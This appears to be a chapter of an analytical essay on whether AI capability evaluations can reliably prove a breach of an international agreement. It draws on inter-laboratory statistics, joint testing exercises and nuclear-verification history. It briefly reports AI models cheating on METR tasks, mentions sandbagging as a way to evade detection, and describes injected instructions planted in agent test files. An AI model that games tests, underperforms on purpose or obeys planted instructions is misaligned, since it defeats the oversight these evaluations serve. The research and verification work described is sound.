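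Much of the evidence was testimony. Refugees from the Hmong, a highland people the CIA had recruited to fight in Laos, said that aircraft had sprayed their villages with a yellow liquid that sounded like rain on the roofs. The physical evidence was a few samples. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported trichothecenes, a family of toxins made by mould, on leaves, in yellow powder and in the blood and urine of alleged victims. A Rutgers University chemist found them in a sample that ABC News had obtained. Government laboratories in Britain, France and Sweden found none in the samples they tested.

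Scientists did agree that the yellow material was mostly pollen. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, saw pollen in a sample under a microscope, and laboratories in six other countries, including the United States, then found the same thing. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, count at least 100 samples from alleged attacks that were examined under a microscope, all of them mainly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added it to help the toxins stay in the body. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that no two spots had the same mixture of pollen, even on a single leaf, which would be odd if the weapon had been mixed in a Soviet factory.

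Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, recognised the spots from their description as bee faeces. In March 1984 he went back with Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading critic of the charge, and a Thai bee expert. They watched a swarm, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more in a few minutes. A later test of the ABC News sample showed that its pollen grains were hollow, as pollen is after a bee digests it.

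Tucker, writing in 2001, and Meselson and Robinson all report that the United States had never withdrawn the charge. Most scientists who have reviewed the affair reject it, but a 2007 review in *Politics and the Life Sciences* argued that someone probably had used a chemical or biological weapon in the region, though it could not determine which.

The negative results from Europe didn't prove that the Minnesota laboratory had made a mistake. The laboratories had different samples, and microorganisms in soil can break trichothecenes down within days, so a defender of the charge could always argue that the toxins in the other samples had broken down. That argument wouldn't be available if the laboratories were testing identical copies of an AI model. But even if every laboratory had found trichothecenes, that would not have proved an attack, because the fungi that make them also grow in Southeast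 Asia. A Canadian military laboratory found fungal toxins in the blood of 5 of 270 people from the region who had never been near yellow rain, and in none of ten alleged victims.

### What can make two scores differ

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories run it. An AI score can have good repeatability and poor reproducibility, because a laboratory that makes the same unusual choice every time will get consistent scores that differ from those of other laboratories. The table lists six sources of variation or error and shows which ones a repeat would expose, assuming the model and tasks stay the same.

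| Source | Would the same laboratory notice it by repeating the test? | Would a second laboratory with its own methods notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness between runs | Yes | Yes |
| Harness | No | Yes |
| Elicitation budget | No | Yes |
| Grader | Only if the grader is inconsistent | Yes |
| Choice of tasks | No | No |
| Faulty test items | No | Only if someone inspects the failures |

The last two rows show errors that a second laboratory would not catch if it used the same tasks. Both laboratories would get the same score even if the tasks were an unlucky sample or the answer key was wrong.

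The error from choosing tasks is the easiest to calculate. The standard error of 3.5 percentage points for a score of 56% on 200 tasks came from the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. The formula assumes that the tasks are unrelated, but they are often related. Suppose the 200 tasks come in 20 groups of ten, and the tasks in each group all involve breaking into the same piece of software. A model that understands the software will pass most of the tasks in that group. If m is the number of tasks in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within it, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.3 the factor is 3.7, so the 200 tasks give only as much precision as about 54 unrelated ones. The standard error rises to 6.8 points, and the 95% interval around 56% runs from 43% to 69%.

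Results also vary between runs, because a model picks each word partly by chance. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two models made ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. One model passed some attempts and failed others on 39 of the tasks, and the other did so on 45.

Running each task several times averages out this randomness, but it can't make up for having too few tasks. Let T be the variance of the model's true success rates from task to task, and W the average variance between runs of the same task. With k runs of each of n unrelated tasks, the standard error is √((T + W/k)/n). At a score of 56%, the two variances add up to 0.246. If W accounts for 0.10 of that, a single run of 200 tasks gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, ten runs give 2.8, and an infinite number of runs would give 2.7. In practice,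 Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in their scores fell over the first five runs and then levelled off.

This assumes that the tasks stand for a wider class. If the agreement bans a score on 200 named tasks, the choice of tasks is no longer a source of error and T drops out of the formula. Ten runs would then give an error of 0.7 points. So two statisticians can honestly report errors of 0.7 and 2.8 points from the same results, because one is measuring performance on the test and the other is measuring performance on everything the test represents. NIST draws the same distinction in its 2026 guidance on benchmark practice and on statistical models for evaluations. Negotiators would have to specify which kind of performance they mean, because otherwise the accuser will quote the smaller error and the accused will quote the larger.

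To account for differences between laboratories, measurement scientists split the total variance of a test result into two parts, R² = r² + L². r is the standard deviation when one laboratory repeats the test, L is the standard deviation between laboratories' long-run averages, and R is the standard deviation of single results from different laboratories. If r is 3 points and L is 6 points, R is 6.7 points. One laboratory that repeated the test ten times would reduce its error only to 6.1 points, because its own systematic error would be the same in every repeat. Four laboratories that each ran the test once would reduce the error of their average to 3.4 points, with fewer than half as many tests.

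An inspectorate could estimate r from its own records, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of L for AI evaluations. The available evidence covers the separate choices that would make laboratories' results differ, and includes one small comparison between two institutes.

### One model, several scores

METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task AI models can handle. Its main figure is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting a successful cheat as a pass gives a higher figure than counting it as a failure. METR had warned that it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures are weak evidence of what the model can do.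 Still, the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and a laboratory that always scored cheating the same way would not discover this difference by repeating the test.

The choice of harness can matter nearly as much. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions or special knowledge. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in memory. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, which is sensible because every model gets the same harness. An inspectorate worried about a dangerous skill would care more about 99.9%, because it shows what the model can do when set up by someone who knows it well. If a treaty set the limit at 80% without specifying the harness, each side could cite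 a genuine test result in its favour.

Faulty test items can bias every laboratory's results in the same direction. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. Reviewers checked 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the full set. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score no more than 84%.

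Errors can also inflate scores. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. On one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, presumably because the right response to many of the requests was to leave the booking alone. A second laboratory would have got the same 38%, but running a blank, such as this do-nothing agent, exposes the error.

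### The joint testing exercises

According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science held joint testing exercises in San Francisco in November 2024 and Paris in February 2025, and published the results of a third in July 2025. The third dealt with agents, and every Network member except the United States took part.

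Singapore led one half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants assembled 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. Singapore ran two unnamed models on all the tasks. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%, though each result came from a single run.

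Two other models graded the agents' work, and then people who spoke the relevant language graded it. One model grader disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one case, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. The human graders called the request malicious, but the model graders judged it harmless. The model graders were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

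Disagreement on this scale could easily decide a case. If a model's true pass rate is 50% and the grader wrongly passes one failure in eight, the score comes out at 56%. Human grading isn't a perfect reference either, as Seah and colleagues report that annotators sometimes reached different verdicts on the same record. Some insisted on a pass or fail where others preferred to mark the task as impossible to judge. The participants found that they should have settled some questions before grading began, such as whether an agent can safely send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

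The British institute led the other half, on hacking, and ran the tests with the European Union's AI Office and Australia. They used two open models and two sets of tasks, Intercode (79 tasks) and the much harder Cybench (40 tasks). In each task the agent has to find a hidden string of text. The standard setup gave it ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens. The institutes then changed one thing at a time to see how each change affected the score.

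Most changes had less effect than the participants expected. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference. One model reached the limit in 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but it had been repeating itself without making progress, and more tokens only let it continue for longer. AISI found in mid-2026 that computing limits do change measured ability, probably because stronger agents can make use of a larger budget. When the testers removed one of the tools for running commands, the agents usually found a simple workaround, and their scores fell only modestly.

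The results for prompts are harder to interpret. A statistical analysis of all the hacking runs found no significant effect from rewording the agent's instructions. Yet on Intercode, one model's average fell from 67.5% with the basic prompt to 62.0% with a prompt that told it to reason in steps, and the other's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with a different prompt. The analysis pooled two models and two sets of tasks, so it may have missed effects specific to one combination. The second drop would take a model from 6.5 percentage points above a 50% limit to 0.8 points above it.

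A keyword search for signs of bugs in the test environment, such as timeouts and missing services, found hits in 40% of one model's failures on Intercode and 13% of the other's. In one task, the instructions referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four failures in ten attempts. In another, both models failed all ten times, at least once because the agent couldn't download a file that was accessible from a web browser. A laboratory whose test machines had a working internet connection might have got a different score on that task without being any better at testing. Seah and colleagues suspect that stronger models would have worked around many of these bugs, but they acknowledge that the scores may be too low.

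This helps explain why two laboratories might disagree, but the exercise was not designed to find out whether they do. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests by itself, and the three institutes that tested hacking divided the variations among themselves. The participants said that "test results and model capabilities are not the primary focus". That was a reasonable choice for a new field, but it means the exercise can't provide the missing estimate of L.

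### What happened when Singapore and Korea ran the same test

Two of the same institutes came closest to repeating an evaluation in a second laboratory. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe 12 everyday office tasks, six written in Singapore and six in South Korea. In one, an agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send round a summary of the previous meeting, without revealing that its employer is thinking of suing. Both institutes tested the same three models, ran each ten times on every task, and graded the results with the same model and written criteria. But each built its own harness and simulated office.

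The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing, as Baek and colleagues report it.

| Tasks written in | Model | Result in Singapore | Result in South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
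| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within five points of each other, which is closer agreement than the rest of the evidence suggests. In the sixth, they differ by 23 points. With 60 runs on each side, that is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though slightly less unlikely than that figure implies because this is the largest of six differences. If the tasks had measured a forbidden skill and the limit had been 50%, Singapore would have found model B in breach and South Korea would have cleared it.

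The models, however, ranked in the same order in both countries on each set of tasks. That would be enough to show which model deserved a closer look, but not to support a charge based on a fixed limit. The order is also less certain than the table suggests, because model B met the largest share of the correctness criteria on both sets of tasks in Singapore, but model A did on the Korean tasks in South Korea.

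Model B leaked nothing in 100% of runs in Singapore and 98.3% in South Korea, so nearly all of the 23-point gap came from whether it did the job correctly. Baek and colleagues don't trace the gap to a single cause, but several differences between the two setups could explain it. In Singapore the agent and a simulated user took turns in a conversation, while in South Korea the agent had to decide to call a tool before it could ask the user anything. The Singapore tasks used imitation or locally installed software, while some of the South Korean tasks connected to live services.

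The institutes also set different limits on the length of a run. Singapore stopped 17 of its 180 runs on the Korean tasks because they ran too long, and excluded them from the calculation. If it had counted them as failures, model B's score would have been 33.3% instead of 36.4%, which is closer to the Korean figure. Either rule could be chosen in good faith, but a treaty that didn't specify one would invite a dispute over about three percentage points.

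Another laboratory might also simulate the user with a different model, and the results could change again. In a few of the runs, the simulated user invented flight details or started acting as the assistant. Caban cites an experiment in which agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

The grading results were the most encouraging. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the model grader on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in South Korea, far more often than in the Network's exercise. The criteria were much more specific this time. For example, the grader had to check whether an email contained an API key, a kind of password for software, rather than whether the agent had leaked anything sensitive.

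Small errors still add up, because each task had between 5 and 15 criteria and a run had to meet all that applied to be fully successful. If a grader is right about each of ten criteria 95.6% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will be right about all ten in only 64% of runs. Raw agreement can also overstate a grader's reliability. Suppose two graders each pass 80% of runs and agree on 80% of them. They would agree on 68% by chance alone. Kappa, a common statistic that corrects for this, would be (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38 on a scale where perfect agreement is 1. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents reported no statistic that corrects for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the share in the whole field could be higher or lower. For scores used to judge compliance, he proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a related measure.

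An accused state's lawyers would quickly find limits in the Singapore–Korea comparison. The two institutes designed the tasks together, knew which models they were testing and reviewed the results together. They also shared a grader, so any bias in it would have affected both sets of scores and made the agreement look better than it was. Two laboratories are also too few to estimate the spread between laboratories reliably. The 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate, even before accounting for noise within each laboratory.

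### A blind comparison on identical weights

A better experiment would be expensive but not especially complicated. An organiser who takes no part in the testing would send the same set of code-named models to, say, ten laboratories. The laboratories would receive the models' weights, which would rule out an unannounced product update as the cause of any difference. They would submit their scores and full records before the organiser revealed which model was which. With ten laboratories, the interval would narrow to between about 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

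The package might contain five models. Two would be exact copies under different names, so each laboratory would repeat a test without knowing it, and that knowledge couldn't influence the estimate of r. Another would be a weak model to serve as a blank. The organiser should also give the models some undisclosed extra training, because an experienced tester can often recognise a well-known model from the way it writes.

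The laboratories would test every model in two rounds. In the first, each laboratory would use its own harness, prompts, elicitation budget and grader. In the second, all would follow one written protocol. With 200 tasks and five runs of each, the experiment would take 100,000 runs. The laboratories could share half the tasks and draw the other half separately from the same class, which would show how much the choice of tasks affects the results.

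Comparing the two rounds would show how much of the disagreement between laboratories negotiators could remove by specifying the method. If the laboratories' averages differed by 8 points in the first round and 1 point in the second, the disagreement would be mostly about method, and a sufficiently detailed protocol would remove it. That result would be the best evidence yet for people who think evaluations can prove a breach. If the laboratories still differed by 6 points while following the same protocol, a single laboratory's score of 56% would be a poor basis for accusing anyone of exceeding a 50% limit, and it would be safer to treat the score as a reason to ask questions. Either way, the parties could use the measured difference to set a guard band.

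Some differences would probably remain even under a common protocol. Laboratories use different chips and software to run a model, and the resulting tiny differences in rounding can lead it to choose a different word. This seldom matters in a short answer, but in an agent's run of several hundred steps, one different command near the start can change everything that follows. The organiser could check for such differences by asking each laboratory to run a few fixed prompts with the model's randomness switched off and comparing the answers.

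No group of AI laboratories appears to have published an experiment like this. The OPCW's proficiency tests show that rival governments can put their laboratories through the same blind examination, and the Network's members already have much of the experience they would need. The comparison would persuade more governments if a Chinese laboratory took part. Using openly available models would make that easier, since no company would have to give its secrets to a foreign institute. The strongest models would be harder to test this way because their developers keep the weights private. The laboratories would probably have to run their tests on the developer's own computers, where the developer could watch every attempt.

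## What rates of false alarms and missed breaches are tolerable

Suppose ten laboratories ran this blind comparison, and their long-run averages for the same model had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Nobody has measured the real figure, but we can use this assumed one to calculate how often an inspectorate would accuse a compliant party and how often it would miss a breach.

In the hypothetical case, the suspect model completed 56% of 200 tasks, and the limit is 50%. A compliant model is hardest to tell from a violator when its true rate is exactly 50%. If the tasks are independent, such a model's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so 56% is 1.7 standard errors above the limit. The model would score 56% or higher about 4.5% of the time. Statisticians call this probability the one-sided p-value, and researchers in many fields treat a p-value below 5% as significant.

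An accuser shouldn't rely on that convention. The 4.5% comes from a bell-curve approximation, and an exact calculation gives about 5.2%, so two honest statisticians could disagree about whether the score meets it. More seriously, both calculations ignore differences between laboratories. Including the assumed spread raises the standard error to √(3.5² + 5²), or 6.1 points. The p-value then rises to about 0.16, so a compliant model at the limit would score 56% or higher about one time in six.

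The inspectorate can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before it brings a charge, but it will then miss more breaches. The table shows the trade-off for one laboratory with 200 tasks.

| Lowest score that leads to a charge | Chance of charging a model at exactly 50% | Chance of catching a model at 60% | Chance of catching a model at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 16% | 74% | 99% |
| 60% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
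| 64% | 1% | 24% | 83% |
| 69% | 0.1% | 7% | 57% |

To keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, the inspectorate can charge a party only when its model scores above 64%. It will catch a violation 90% of the time only if the model's true rate is at least about 72%. A party could exceed the limit by ten points and be charged only about one time in four. These figures assume that the model did its best, so sandbagging would further lower the chance of catching it.

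The false-alarm rates are worst cases, because they apply to a model exactly at the limit. If a model's true rate is 45%, its chance of scoring above 64% is less than 0.1%. A cautious developer could protect itself from false alarms by staying a few points under the limit. But a developer that competes on capability has reason to build as close to the limit as it can, where false alarms are most likely.

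### More tasks or more laboratories

An inspectorate with more money could pay for more tasks or more laboratories. The next table compares the two options. Every row except the first again assumes a 5-point spread between laboratories.

| Test | Score needed for a 1% false-alarm rate | True rate that the test catches 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, 200 tasks, no spread between laboratories | 58.2% | 62.6% |
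| One laboratory, 200 tasks | 64.2% | 71.8% |
| One laboratory, 2,000 tasks | 61.9% | 68.5% |
| One laboratory, unlimited tasks | 61.6% | 68.0% |
| Four laboratories, 200 tasks each | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Ten laboratories, 200 tasks each | 54.5% | 57.0% |

Using ten times as many tasks lowers the required score by only about two points, and adding more beyond that has almost no effect. The total error is √(0.25/n + 0.05²), where n is the number of tasks, and the second term doesn't depend on n. If k laboratories each draw their own tasks, the inspectorate can divide the whole variance by k. Ten laboratories with 200 tasks each therefore give a much smaller error than one laboratory with 2,000.

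This works only if the laboratories' errors are independent. If four laboratories used the same 200 tasks, the required score could be as high as 60%.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed spread. For a 1% false-alarm rate, one laboratory with 200 tasks would need a score of 59% if the spread were 2 points and 75% if it were 10 points. An inspectorate therefore can't reliably state its false-alarm rate until it has measured the spread.

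### How many alarms would be true

An inspectorate with a 5% false-alarm rate could still be wrong in most of its accusations. If it tests 100 models, two of which are in breach, and catches 90% of breaches, it can expect 1.8 true alarms. It can also expect false alarms on 5% of the 98 compliant models, or 4.9. Only about 27% of its alarms (1.8 of 6.7) would be true.

Better detection would hardly raise the share of alarms that are true, which would be only 29% even if the inspectorate caught every breach. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more, because compliant models far outnumber those in breach. With 90% detection, about 65% of alarms would be true at a 1% false-alarm rate, and about 95% at a 0.1% rate.

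The parties can use these figures to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate. If they think a false charge does nine times as much harm as a missed breach, they should bring a charge only when a breach is at least 90% likely. In this example, a 1% false-alarm rate would be too high and a 0.1% rate would be low enough.

The share of alarms that are true also rises if the inspectorate tests only models it already has reason to suspect. If 20 of the 100 models were in breach, 82% of alarms would be true even with a 5% false-alarm rate. An undeclared training run or a credible whistleblower can therefore make the same score much more convincing. But the accused state will dispute any estimate of how common breaches are, and because no agreement is in force, there is no record to settle the question.

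### Testing the same party many times

A low false-alarm rate per test can become a high rate per party. If an inspectorate tests a model at the limit every month, with a 1% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11%. If a party has 20 such models, each tested quarterly, the chance is 55%. These figures assume independent errors. If the same laboratory ran every test, its errors would be similar each time, so fewer parties would face a false alarm, but those that did would face them repeatedly.

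An accuser could also exploit repeated testing. If ten laboratories test a model whose true rate is 50%, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them gets a score of 56% or higher. The highest of the ten scores will average about 59%. Without falsifying anything, an accuser could make a compliant model look well over the limit by publishing only the highest score.

An agreement could prevent this by requiring the inspectorate to register every test in advance and count every result. It could also set the false-alarm rate for a whole year. Keeping the yearly chance of a false alarm at 1% over 12 tests would mean a rate of about 0.08% per test, which raises the required score for one laboratory from 64% to 69%.

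A second test is often a better remedy. If a model scored above 60%, another laboratory would test it on fresh tasks, and the inspectorate would bring a charge only if the second score also exceeded 60%. A model at the limit would exceed 60% on both tests about once in 400 times, while a model at 70% would do so about nine times in ten.

### How nuclear inspectors chose their rates

The IAEA set out its statistical practice in the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary. In plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid, inspectors compare the recorded amount with the measured amount and call the difference "material unaccounted for". This difference is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. Before inspectors test whether it indicates a loss, they therefore fix the probability of a false alarm, generally at a low level such as 1%. They also choose the probability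 of detecting a loss, usually 20%, 50% or 90%.

These detection rates are for the loss of a set amount, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the quantity with which the IAEA thinks a state might be able to make a bomb. If the measurement error in a plant's plutonium balance has a standard deviation of 2.2 kilograms, an alarm set at 5.1 kilograms has a 1% false-alarm rate and catches the loss of 8 kilograms about 90% of the time. If the standard deviation is 8 kilograms, the alarm has to be set at 18.6 kilograms to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, and the chance of catching the same loss falls to 9%. The agency therefore warns that detection is unlikely in plants with poor measurements or very large stocks.

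To detect a loss of nuclear material 90% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate, the loss has to be about 3.6 standard deviations, assuming a normal distribution (2.33 for the false-alarm rate plus 1.28 for the detection rate). By the same arithmetic, an AI evaluation with a standard error of 6.1 points needs a gap of about 22 points, so the inspectorate can reliably catch only models that score about 72% or higher. It is hard to say whether a 22-point gap is acceptable, because nobody has defined an AI equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium.

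The IAEA also has a formula for the number of items to check, n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the total number of items, D is the number a cheater would have to tamper with, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of those. If a cheater must take material from ten of 100 containers, inspectors need to check 21 to have a 90% chance of choosing at least one of the ten. Inspectors of AI models would have a harder task, because one forbidden model is enough for a breach. With D = 1, they would have to test 90 of a party's 100 models. If each test had only a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden model, the inspectors' overall chance of finding it would be 81%.

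The IAEA's 1% false-alarm rate is a poor precedent for accusing a state of a violation, though. The agency says it keeps the rate low to limit the number of false anomalies that inspectors must investigate. A nuclear alarm leads to more measurements and questions, which a state can usually answer without being publicly accused. If an AI score led straight to an accusation, the parties would have good reason to demand a lower rate.

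### Guard bands and the choice of limit

Other kinds of measurement also need guard bands. A radar gun with a standard error of 2 km/h needs a guard band of about 6 km/h if police want to fine no more than one in a thousand drivers going exactly at the speed limit. Where the limit is 100 km/h, they would fine only drivers with readings above about 106. In the AI case, a 1% false-alarm rate requires a guard band of 14 points.

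An inspector can place the guard band on either side of the limit, depending on which error she wants to avoid. JCGM 106, an international guide to deciding whether a measured item meets a specification, distinguishes the consumer's risk of accepting a bad item from the producer's risk of having a good one rejected. A buyer of aircraft bolts would place the guard band inside the specification and reject doubtful bolts. Under a treaty, the consumer's risk is a missed breach, which harms the other states, and the producer's risk is a false alarm, which harms the accused state.

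With a 1% error rate, the inspectorate would need a score above 64% to prove a breach, and the party would need a score below 36% to prove compliance. A single laboratory could not prove either with a score in between, including 56%, so the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof.

A guard band above the limit also lets parties work out how far they can probably exceed it. Drivers who know that the police ignore readings under 106 may drive at 104. Negotiators who believe that the danger begins at 50% could respond by setting the legal limit lower. They would have to set it at about 28% to catch a model at 50% about 90% of the time while keeping false alarms to 1%. That would also forbid models between 28% and 50% that nobody considers dangerous, so developers would have a strong reason to pay for more laboratories to narrow the guard band.

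*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar margin in case a party combines a small violation at a declared computing site with another at a hidden site, each below the size that inspectors look for. Inspectors could guard against this by halving the threshold for each kind of site.

### When the party knows the rule

The calculations so far treat a model's true rate as fixed, but a government that knows the charging rule can choose how far to exceed the limit. Game theorists study such problems as inspection games, in which the inspector and the inspected party each choose a strategy while anticipating the other's. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described the usual working assumption that the other side will cheat if it is confident enough that nobody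 will catch it.

In a simple version, G is the gain from an undetected breach, P is the loss from being charged, d is the chance that a breach is detected, and α is the false-alarm rate. If a charge cancels the gain, a party that cheats can expect a payoff of (1 − d)G − dP. A party that complies can expect −αP, because it may be falsely charged. Complying is therefore better when (d − α)P is greater than (1 − d)G.

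If the harm from being charged is three times the gain from cheating and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the chance of detection has to exceed 26% to deter cheating. Under the 64% rule, a party that builds a model with a true rate of 60% has only a 24% chance of being detected, so it is slightly better off cheating. At a true rate of 70%, the chance of detection is 83%, and the party is worse off cheating unless the gain is far larger. A government would therefore prefer to exceed the limit by a modest amount. Nuclear inspectors face the same tactic when a cheater removes an amount of material small enough to pass as measurement error, which the IAEA calls diversion into material unaccounted for.

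False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government that expects a charge whatever it does has less to lose by cheating. If the false-alarm rate in this example rose to 20% and nothing else changed, the detection rate would have to exceed 40% to deter cheating. But a rule that is too cautious about charging can also fail to deter. If the inspectorate acted on scores above 60%, the chance of catching a model at 60% would rise to about 50%, enough to deter that breach. The false-alarm rate would then be 5%, and the inspectorate would wrongly charge more of the models exactly at the limit.

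Baker and colleagues note that a rational violator will cheat where inspectors are least likely to catch it, so the weakest part of a verification system largely determines the strength of the whole. Suppose an inspectorate can run one test a month. Its hacking test catches 90% of breaches and its biology test only 30%. If it chooses between them with equal probability, a party that breaches the biology limit faces a 15% chance of detection each month. The inspectorate should use the weaker test more often. If it picks the biology test with 75% probability, the chance of detection is 22.5% for both kinds of breach, and the party gains nothing by switching between them.

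### Combining several methods

Baker and colleagues judged possible ways of verifying AI agreements by how likely each was to quickly detect a violation by a highly motivated major government, and how often legitimate variation would cause false alarms. They also considered confidentiality, security, cost and how soon each method could be ready.

Their summary describes the accuracy of six methods in words instead of percentages. Security features built into AI chips might eventually have the smallest margins of error, but current chips are probably too easy to hack. External sensors, such as power meters, are less precise and suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence need less new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear. A negotiator can use these judgements to decide which methods to develop,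 but not to calculate how many accusations would be false.

Baker and colleagues suggest using the methods together, since they are largely independent. This would improve detection but also add false alarms. In an invented example where six independent methods each catch half of all violations and have a 2% false-alarm rate, at least one would catch a given violation 98% of the time, but at least one would also flag a compliant party 11% of the time. If the inspectorate acted only when at least two methods flagged a party, it would still catch 89% of violations, and the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.6%. An inspectorate might therefore prefer two mediocre methods that fail for different reasons to one good test.

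### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. In the 1980s the US government charged that the Soviet Union had "likely" violated it. Americans argued over whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, and the measurements of their size were uncertain.

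American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from distant seismographs. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the formula as M = A + B log q + a bias correction, where M is the seismic magnitude and q is the yield in kilotons. Analysts obtained A and B from explosions of known size, mainly American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep beneath both sites is hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, absorbs less, so an explosion there produces a stronger signal than an equally large one in Nevada. Without the right correction, the formula overestimated the yield of Soviet tests.

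American scientists had known about the problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, where the rock also absorbs less seismic energy. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Under a 150-kiloton limit, a rival government relying on that estimate would have accused the United States of testing at twice the limit, when the actual yield was little more than half of it.

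To remedy this, the treaty required each side, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two past tests at each geologically distinct site, along with other technical data, so that analysts could set the correction accurately. But the United States did not seek ratification for years, and the exchange did not happen until June 1988. Meanwhile, some senators argued that the treaty wasn't ready for ratification because nobody could measure Soviet tests with enough confidence.

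Critics of the Soviet Union distrusted the correction. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* that President Jimmy Carter's administration had introduced it in 1977 instead of challenging Moscow. Tests that had looked like 300 kilotons then appeared to comply. The timing was suspicious, because Carter wanted a complete test ban. But LONGSHOT had shown 12 years earlier that the formula could be badly wrong outside Nevada, so the correction had a sound physical basis whatever Carter's motives.

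Other scientists thought that the government still hadn't corrected enough. Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that poor allowance for geological differences had inflated estimates of Soviet yields and led to incorrect claims of cheating. Van der Vink and Paine report that with the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but by no more than random error would explain. The Soviet Union carried out about 278 underground explosions between 1976 and 1990. If 50 were exactly at the limit, a rule with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag two or three by chance, on average.

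Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned for a test ban, so he was no more neutral than the Heritage Foundation. But Baker, in his later review of nuclear treaties, also found no clear violation of any test ban.

In August and September 1988, the two governments held a joint experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The American method used a cable buried near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. Distant seismographs recorded the same explosions, so analysts could compare seismic estimates with the cable measurements. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the experiment's success led to ratification of the treaty on 11 December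 1990.

### Why bias near a limit is worse than noise

The Soviet case involved both random error and bias. Suppose a country carries out 20 tests of 100 kilotons each, and random error puts 95% of estimates within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. On average, only one test in 40 would appear to exceed 150 kilotons, and the average estimate would be close to 100, so a sensible analyst would dismiss an occasional high reading.

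If the formula also doubles every yield estimate, about 18 of the 20 tests appear to exceed the limit. Because the readings agree, the analyst sees what looks like a pattern of cheating. More seismographs would only make her more confident, since they would all record the same strong waves.

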